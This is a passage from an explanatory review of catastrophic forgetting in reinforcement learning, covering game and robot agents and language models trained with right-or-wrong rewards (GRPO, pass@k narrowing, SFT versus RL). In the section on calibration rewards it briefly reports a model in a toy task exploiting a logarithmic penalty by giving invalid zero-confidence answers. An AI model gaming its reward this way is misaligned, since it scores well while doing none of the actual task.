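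In the third experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall, in that order. It had already mastered the last two stages. Without protection against forgetting, it lost both skills while learning the first two stages, and it took about as long to learn the whole task as an arm that started with random weights.

With behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. If the stages were independent and equally hard, it would have to succeed at each one about 95% of the time. Episodic memory came second and EWC third.

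Reordering the stages gave strong evidence that the delay caused the forgetting. When the stages the arm already knew came first, it kept practising them and forgot nothing. Fine-tuning without protection then did as well as the protected versions, and sometimes slightly better.

The researchers also varied the number of unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones. They scored the benefit of earlier training on a scale where 0 means no advantage over random weights and 1 means perfect performance from the start. The table gives the scores for pushing an object around a wall.

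| Unfamiliar stages first | No protection | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Even one unfamiliar stage removed most of the benefit when there was no protection. Larger networks did not reliably forget less.

### Why kickstarting works in NetHack but fails elsewhere

In NetHack, the starting network already played reasonably well on the first level. The kickstarting penalty therefore kept the agent close to sensible behaviour in the states it visited. As the agent survived longer and reached deeper levels, the penalty applied there too.

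In *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot task, the old policy had never trained in the CLOSE states. Kickstarting pushed the agent to copy the old policy there, where it most needed to change. It also gave the agent no practice in FAR states, because the agent wasn't reaching them. Wołczyk and colleagues found that kickstarting failed completely in this setting. Behavioural cloning on stored FAR states left the agent free to learn in the CLOSE states.

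With kickstarting, the agent also got worse at NetHack's Sokoban level, a puzzle in a side branch of the dungeon where the player has to push boulders into pits. The agent didn't reach the level early in fine-tuning, so kickstarting gave it no practice there. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on the puzzle because it used recorded games by AutoAscend, which included it.

The reward encouraged the agent to forget Sokoban because solving the puzzle brings no immediate points, even though the level unlocks equipment that is valuable later in the game. Kickstarting had trouble with the puzzle but still had the highest overall score, so the best method for one skill may not be the best for the whole task. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest trying both methods when in doubt, and see combining their strengths as important future work.

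Kickstarting may still protect some skills that the agent isn't rehearsing. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured on the new task. Kickstarting keeps this divergence small, but its results on Sokoban suggest that this is not always enough to prevent forgetting.

With kickstarting, the robot in the yard would rehearse only right bends. Its owner would do better to record it driving some left bends before fine-tuning, then use behavioural cloning on those recordings. This would preserve only what the robot already did on left bends, so it would not help a robot that had never learned to drive them.

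### Starting again from a crash

Practising old situations doesn't always improve results. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) trained a simulated car to reach a target without hitting the boundaries or a second car that moved at random. The car earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for a collision. After hundreds of millions of steps, it still crashed occasionally. Ferguson and Law suspected that it was forgetting about crashes as they became rarer.

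They tried the following remedy:

1. The program saves the state at the start of each run.
2. If the run ends with a negative reward, the program adds its starting state to a store.
3. Each new run begins, with a fixed probability, from one of the stored states.

This changed the value function noticeably, and the car drove more cautiously, but the average reward did not improve. Ferguson and Law called their version naive and thought a better one might still work.

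The result may have several causes. The program saved the start of the run instead of the moments before the crash. Since the other car moved at random, a new run from the same start might never lead to the same danger. More caution could also have prevented some crashes while making the car slower or less likely to reach its target, but the paper doesn't report these effects separately.

Forgetting may not have been the main problem either. The car's readings of its own position and the other car's had random errors, typically a tenth of the width of the area, so some crashes may have come from poor information. Saunders and colleagues had tested for forgetting in *Pong* by switching learning off, but Ferguson and Law did not run this test.

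Lipton and colleagues had also found that replaying catastrophes helped little and that intrinsic fear worked better. Replay did help in the robot-arm experiments, where the old examples showed how to succeed.

### When old examples go out of date

A stored example can also mislead an agent if it records a poor estimate. *Don't Forget the Critic* (Poole, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of rehearsal for DQNs, which choose actions from learned values and have no separate policy. The method stores a state, an action and the value the network gave them at the time, then penalises the squared difference between that value and the network's current estimate for the same pair.

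In one test, agents learned five versions of a task in which they had to find a staircase. Some versions hid most of the room or added monsters and traps. The agents went through the series four times, with 300,000 steps on each version. The table gives the average reward over the five versions.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 0.60 |
| Rehearsal of stored values | 0.64 |
| DQN with a buffer large enough for the whole series | 0.67 |
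| EWC | 0.72 |
| Double DQN | 0.77 |
| Improved rehearsal of stored values | 0.91 |

Simple rehearsal either worked well or failed almost completely on three of the five versions. If an agent had not learned the first version properly, the program stored its bad value estimates and then trained the network to reproduce them. This made that version and similar ones harder to learn later.

The improved method adds examples throughout training, regularly updates the stored values for the current version of the task, and applies the penalty from the start. It scored highest on all five versions. But it requires information about which version the agent is playing, and the versions were fairly similar, so it may not work as well on a series of unrelated tasks.

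A large replay buffer helped at first, but the agent had begun to forget by the fourth time through the series. Double DQN, which reduces the overestimation of values, did better than EWC even though it was not designed to prevent forgetting. Some apparent forgetting may therefore come from unstable value estimates, which a better learning algorithm can stabilise.

Recent robot studies also give mixed results for replay. *RECALL* (2026) fine-tuned robots on demonstrations of how to recover from failures, and found that replaying old demonstrations balanced old and new skills better than EWC did. *ACCRUE* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a series of tasks, and ordinary replay led to a forgetting score of 0.529, compared with 0.037 for the paper's own method. Part of the difference may arise because demonstrations supply the correct action directly, whereas reinforcement learning usually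 has to judge old experience with a value function that is still changing. However, the studies also used different tasks and measures.

### The cost of protecting old skills

Behavioural cloning and episodic memory need old data, but sometimes only a little. In the robot-arm task, behavioural cloning still worked well with 100 stored examples instead of 10,000, although performance fell further at first. Wang and colleagues note that limited storage or privacy concerns can prevent developers from keeping any old data. EWC and kickstarting avoid this problem because they need only information about the old network. EWC also takes less computing than the other methods because it doesn't process extra examples at each training step.

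Every method can protect bad habits along with good ones. If the old policy took left bends too slowly, behavioural cloning would penalise the robot for speeding up. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues gradually reduced the kickstarting penalty, halving it about every 35,000 training steps, so that the agent could move away from the old policy. Reducing the penalty makes sense when the reward will eventually maintain the useful skills. In the yard, the reward would not maintain the skill of taking left bends, so that skill would lose its protection as the penalty faded.

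Protecting old skills can also make it harder to learn new ones. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an inherent trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. In *RECALL*, the robot trained with a strong EWC penalty succeeded in 90.8% of attempts at the tasks it was supposed to retain, but in only 32.0% at the tasks for which it had received new demonstrations. Very small training steps had a similar effect.

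In the parking experiments of *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, EWC reduced forgetting in PPO but did not eliminate it, and changing the strength of its penalty made little difference. The paper suggests that stronger penalties may make new tasks harder to learn.

The trade-off is partly a matter of where the penalty applies. *CRL-VLA* (2026) notes that many methods limit changes to the policy in every state, and argues for controlling old and new tasks separately. Behavioural cloning already does this to some extent, because its penalty covers only the stored states. (Developers of language models also use KL penalties to limit how far a model moves from its starting point.)

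How much protection an agent needs depends on its situation. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that agents in continuously changing environments did worse mainly because of instability, and less because of a lack of plasticity. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that no single approach suits all fine-tuning. Developers therefore have to measure old and new skills together when they choose training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that tuning a language model only for gains on a new task can cause severe forgetting.

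Sometimes the old and new tasks require different behaviour in the same state. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 master's thesis that appeared online in 2026, agents that stored their values in lookup tables learned a route through a network of paths, then trained on a version in which some paths led elsewhere. Some agents later took thousands of extra steps on the original network. Lookup tables avoid interference, but training on the new network could have overwritten entries that the agents needed for the old one.

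The thesis did not find a statistically significant effect of the similarity between the two networks on forgetting. Its measure was rough, because it counted any change in the number of steps as forgetting, even an improvement. The thesis also didn't test any of the methods for protecting old skills. If the correct turn at a fork is left in one network and right in the other, rehearsal alone could not fully solve the conflict, because the agent also needs to know which network it is in.

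## Does this happen to language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards?

Language models first learn from large amounts of text. Many developers then train them further by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each answer. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

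The state is the problem plus the text written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a run is one complete answer. The reward is narrow, because it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and sparse, because it arrives only at the end. As a result, the model may never learn to solve problems that it never happens to get right, and it may lose abilities that the training problems don't use.

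### Eight answers to one problem

A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), makes the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers with one another. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for an answer's advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

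The algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one.

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and is right once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. If seven of the eight answers are right, each correct one gets only +0.38, so a rare success counts about seven times as much as a common one.

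If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group adds nothing to the update. The agent in the corridor likewise learned nothing from failed runs. A group of eight correct answers also adds nothing. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, about 92% of groups contain only wrong answers. With 32 answers per group, about 72% still would.

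The DAPO algorithm keeps sampling until it has enough groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Yue and colleagues report that this takes about three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. DAPO doesn't help with problems the model always fails. Another method, RL-ZVP, recovers a learning signal from groups in which every answer gets the same reward, according to *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026).

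### One try and 256 tries

Yue and colleagues asked whether this training teaches a model new solutions or makes it more likely to produce ones it could already find. In the second case, the original model should also find the solutions if it gets enough tries, so they measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

To get a stable estimate, they generated a larger number of answers, n, and counted the correct ones, c. They then calculated the chance that a random selection of k answers would include a correct one:

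pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 53%.

In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 math problems. They tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
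|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as likely as the original model to solve a new problem in one try. But with 256 tries, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 new problems than the original did.

An example with two problems shows how both changes can happen at once. Suppose the original model solves the first problem in 10% of tries and the second in 1%. Its average chance of solving a problem is 5.5% with one try and about 96% with 256 tries. After training, it solves the first in 90% of tries and the second in 0.01%. Its average chance rises to 45% with one try but falls to about 51% with 256 tries, because it now almost never solves the second problem.

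On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 in repeated tries and a trained version solved 19, all of which the original also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one problem that its starting model missed, but failed on four that the starting model solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training did not create fundamentally new ways of reasoning. But a distilled model, which is trained on answers from a stronger model, did better than the original model at every number of tries they tested. Outside data can therefore supply solutions that the model's own attempts don't contain.

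The researchers also tried to prevent the narrowing. Using larger groups of 32 answers in training helped slightly, but the original model still did better when given enough tries. It also stayed ahead when they made the trained model's answers more random. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model left the success rate in one try about the same but greatly reduced the success rate within 128 tries.

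The early losses are small, and they don't appear with every algorithm. After training with Reinforce++, the model did slightly better than the original when each had 256 tries per problem, on both the training problems and new ones. The longer GRPO runs give stronger evidence of narrowing.

### What success in many tries can mislead about

A model given many tries can reach a correct answer by guessing. If a problem has 1,000 equally plausible answers, random guessing finds the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing code that passes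 every test is almost impossible.

A high score doesn't mean that a user would benefit. If the model gives one right answer and 255 wrong ones, somebody still has to pick out the right one, which is hard unless a program can check the answers.

A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 2% chance of solving it on each try would still fail all of 128 tries about 8% of the time.

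The average can also hide changes in which problems the model solves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the model initially failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. When the researchers updated the model using only problems it had failed in all eight initial tries, it solved more problems on difficult benchmarks within 256 tries than the original model did.

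*Flat-RLVR* (2026) found a similar exchange. After GRPO training, the model lost 6.3% of the problems it could originally solve and gained 5.4%. The losses count as forgetting because the original model could sometimes solve those problems. The model never learned the problems that neither version can solve.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) highlights losses on borderline problems, which a model solves only occasionally and where extra tries are most useful. It recommends reporting how many problems a model could solve before training but not after, along with the model's final score. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* finds losses within a single set of training problems and proposes revisiting the ones the model had mastered.

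### Evidence for new abilities

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, found that reinforcement learning could get a model to solve problems it did not originally solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that this happened on tasks where the original model did poorly, in particular puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions.

*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a clearer case, in which a model was trained on a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, with 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before training, the model solved none in 128 tries. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved the whole family.

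*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested a model on problems at five levels of difficulty. At the higher levels, the ordinary method needed more than the 256 tokens the model could write, so it needed a shorter one. In 64 tries, the original model solved half the problems at the easiest level and none at the three hardest. It had almost no success on the hard problems even with 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved them reliably within 16 tries.

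These gains may not be typical. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) selected mathematics problems that the original models could not solve in 1,024 tries. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved only a modest share of them, while distilled models did much better. The paper suggests that the problem may be exploration, because the models could learn the solutions but did not find them on their own.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each at least once in 64 tries. Most of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. GSM8K problems are fairly easy, so this result doesn't contradict the gains on the harder puzzles.

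Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model new solutions, but only if training somehow produces a first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of training problems, can help a model go beyond its original abilities. Starting an agent near its goal has a similar purpose.

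### Training on only right or only wrong answers

GRPO raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu and colleagues studied these two changes separately and found that lowering the probability of wrong answers can be effective on its own.

Training only on right answers can favour one correct method over another. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X in 80% of tries and by method Y in 10%, and fails in the other 10%. If it samples eight answers and all of them use method X, rewarding them makes X more likely. When X reaches 84%, Y falls to about 8%, although Y is also correct. Training only on wrong answers would change nothing here, because all eight answers are right.

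When every answer in a group is wrong, training can still use them by making each one less likely. But this helps little if the model is no more likely to choose the right answer than any other. If it chooses evenly among 1,001 answers and training rules out one wrong answer, its chance of being right rises only from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 1,000. *AGPO* (2026) describes this as pruning, and warns that it works poorly when the starting model is weak or the number of possible answers is vast.

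The contrast between the two methods depends on small samples and the details of the algorithm. Plain policy gradient gives the same update for rewards of 1 and 0 as for rewards of 0 and −1 when averaged over every possible answer, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update.

Some wrong answers are also more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a study by Hamdan and Yuret in which a model learned substantially more from near misses than from random mistakes. The paper's own method trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses those answers as training examples.

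### Confidence that the reward doesn't check

A right-or-wrong reward also doesn't score a model's stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.6 whether it claims to be 60% sure or completely certain. The reward therefore doesn't train it to be well calibrated, which would mean being right in about 60% of the cases where it claims to be 60% sure. Guessing also gets a higher average reward than admitting ignorance, since a wrong answer and no answer both get 0.

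In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues add a penalty for badly stated confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the resulting reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 0.6, but only 0.2 if it states 1. For any chance p of being right, the best stated confidence is p, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model can still increase its reward by answering more accurately.

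A logarithmic penalty also encourages the model to state its confidence honestly, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. A model that gives an invalid answer and states a confidence of 0 earns 0. With natural logarithms and honestly stated confidence, a real attempt earns less than 0 on average unless its chance of being right is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task where the model had to choose an "arm". With the logarithmic penalty, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect but its accuracy was 0%. With the squared penalty, it kept making real choices and was right 34.4% of the time, with an average calibration error of 0.02.

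### Supervised fine-tuning forgets more

Researchers have tested whether training a language model on one task damages its other abilities by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, as well as on a set of mathematics problems and two sets of safety tests. The examples for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger model. The table gives the changes for the two largest models in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved slightly on the other tests.

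| Model | Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
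| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both models more than GRPO did on instructions, and improved Qwen slightly more on knowledge, but it did more damage elsewhere in every case. A smaller step size reduced this damage, but the model did not perform as well on the new task, even with more training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning across a broader range of settings. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can in simulation. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and picked those that best combined new and old skills. As the models improved at the new task, reinforcement learning left their old skills almost unchanged, while supervised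 fine-tuning reduced them substantially. The difference was greatest in mathematics. They used no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the result.

Whether a model trains on its own answers seems to affect forgetting more than the rest of the algorithm does. In the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues had a model generate new answers throughout training and trained it only on the correct ones. It forgot roughly as little as a model trained with GRPO. A model trained on both good and bad answers from other sources forgot roughly as much as one trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

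Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. They also found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting if the model generated new examples before each pass through the problems. Developers may therefore be able to avoid much of the forgetting without generating new answers at every step.

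### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL divergence between the model before and after training, measured on the new task. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X in 30% of tries, by method Y in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. The closest policy that is always correct keeps X and Y in the same proportion, so it uses X 75% of the time and Y 25%. Its KL divergence from the original is about 0.92. If a teacher's examples always use Y, a model that fully learns to copy them is also always correct, but its divergence is about 2.30.

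Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives and makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, policy gradient reaches the always-correct policy closest to the original. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model towards the examples, however much they differ from the answers it already gives.

They tested the explanation on a small network trained on handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many policies could score 100%. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that skill it lost. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the larger language models, KL divergence accounted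 for 71%.

Because the digit task was simple, the researchers could also calculate the labels that would keep the network as close as possible to its original policy. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore preserve old skills if its examples are close enough to what the model already does.

The evidence from Chen and colleagues is weaker. Across their models and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation. For example, a small Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks after one kind of supervised fine-tuning, with a divergence of 3.0, but only 11.9 points after another kind, with a divergence of 9.2.

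The model that lost 14.0 points had trained on correct answers from its own original version. According to the explanation in *RL's Razor*, training on such answers should lead to the closest always-correct policy and cause little forgetting. But the model made two passes through a fixed set of answers and may have learned their particular wording as well as the skill, which could explain the loss. GRPO, by contrast, generated new answers as the model changed.

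*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this idea. In a simple mathematical model, fitting the style of correct examples could disturb earlier learning, even though every example had the right meaning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter language model and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind its old skills, though the model learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence alone did not fully predict which skills the model lost.

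### Where reinforcement learning still forgets

Later studies partly confirm the advantage of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that methods using a model's current answers largely avoided severe forgetting when models were trained on programming. In early tests on legal material, *CapTrack* (2026) measured an average decline of about 4% after GRPO, and larger declines in following instructions and keeping to a required format.

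*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports severe forgetting under both methods. The researchers trained models that handle images and text in turn on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because older ones may have been part of a model's original training, which would make those skills easier to keep.

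They argue that measuring KL divergence on the new task can miss forgetting on other tasks. A model trained on financial charts can stay close to its old behaviour on them while changing a great deal on medical questions. Kickstarting had the same weakness in NetHack, where it preserved the agent's behaviour only in the situations the agent was visiting. In their experiments, GRPO's usual KL penalty did not reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

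Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on forgetting when the divergence is measured on the old task:

loss in average reward ≤ B × √(H × KL / 2)

Here B is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and KL is the average divergence per token. With right-or-wrong rewards and answers of up to 200 tokens, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the average divergence is 0.0001 or less. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

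Measuring this divergence requires old data, which developers may no longer have. Luo and colleagues instead find the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and penalise further changes to them. Their method resembles EWC but takes less computing because it doesn't calculate each weight's importance from gradients. They report less forgetting in models of three sizes.

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found forgetting with GRPO when a model learned to detect new kinds of object in stages. GRPO's forgetting score was 6.67, compared with 1.39 for a method that favored answers close to the previous policy. When the models answered without reasoning first, the scores rose to 13.05 and 2.46.

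A language model can also keep its scores on other tasks while losing rare solutions to the problems it practises. Most of these comparisons measure ordinary accuracy on other tasks, so they wouldn't show the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found when they gave models 256 tries at each problem.

### Why game and robot agents can forget more

The game and robot agents in earlier experiments often lost much of their old skill, even when they learned from their own current behaviour, as the unprotected NetHack agent did. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar collapse in VPT, an agent that had learned to play Minecraft from videos. VPT improved at first during reinforcement learning, but its performance collapsed when researchers removed the KL penalty that kept it close to its earlier policy.

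Language models can often solve some of the new problems before training starts, so a small change in their policy may be enough. An agent that must learn an unfamiliar part of a game may have to change much more. In a simple simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

Different tasks may also interfere with each other less in a large language model, because the wording of a request shows which task it is. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that learning a new behaviour disturbs a correct old one exponentially less as the two become more distinct. The robot in the yard used the same two weights to steer in both kinds of bend, so it lacked this separation.

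Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) show in *Simple Recipe Works* that robot models can also avoid most forgetting. They took a large model already trained on robot data and used reinforcement learning to train it on simulated handling tasks, one after another. By the end, it succeeded in 81.2%, 93.2% and 89.8% of attempts on three sets of tasks. Its average performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 points in the first set and 1.0 in the second, and rose by 2.4 points in the third.

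The model was trained without old examples or a penalty for changing its weights. On the first set of tasks, adding such a penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), lowered its final success rate to 66.1%, because the penalty made new tasks harder to learn.

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of a large pretrained model, training on its current behaviour, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Removing any one of the three significantly increased forgetting. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, a rank-32 correction to a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights has 256,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

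In the parking experiments in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm with a replay buffer kept its old skill longest, but its buffer contained examples of the old parking task. In the language-model comparisons, supervised fine-tuning used other sources' answers to the new task, which gave the model no practice at its old ones. The parking result therefore does not contradict the advantage of on-policy data.
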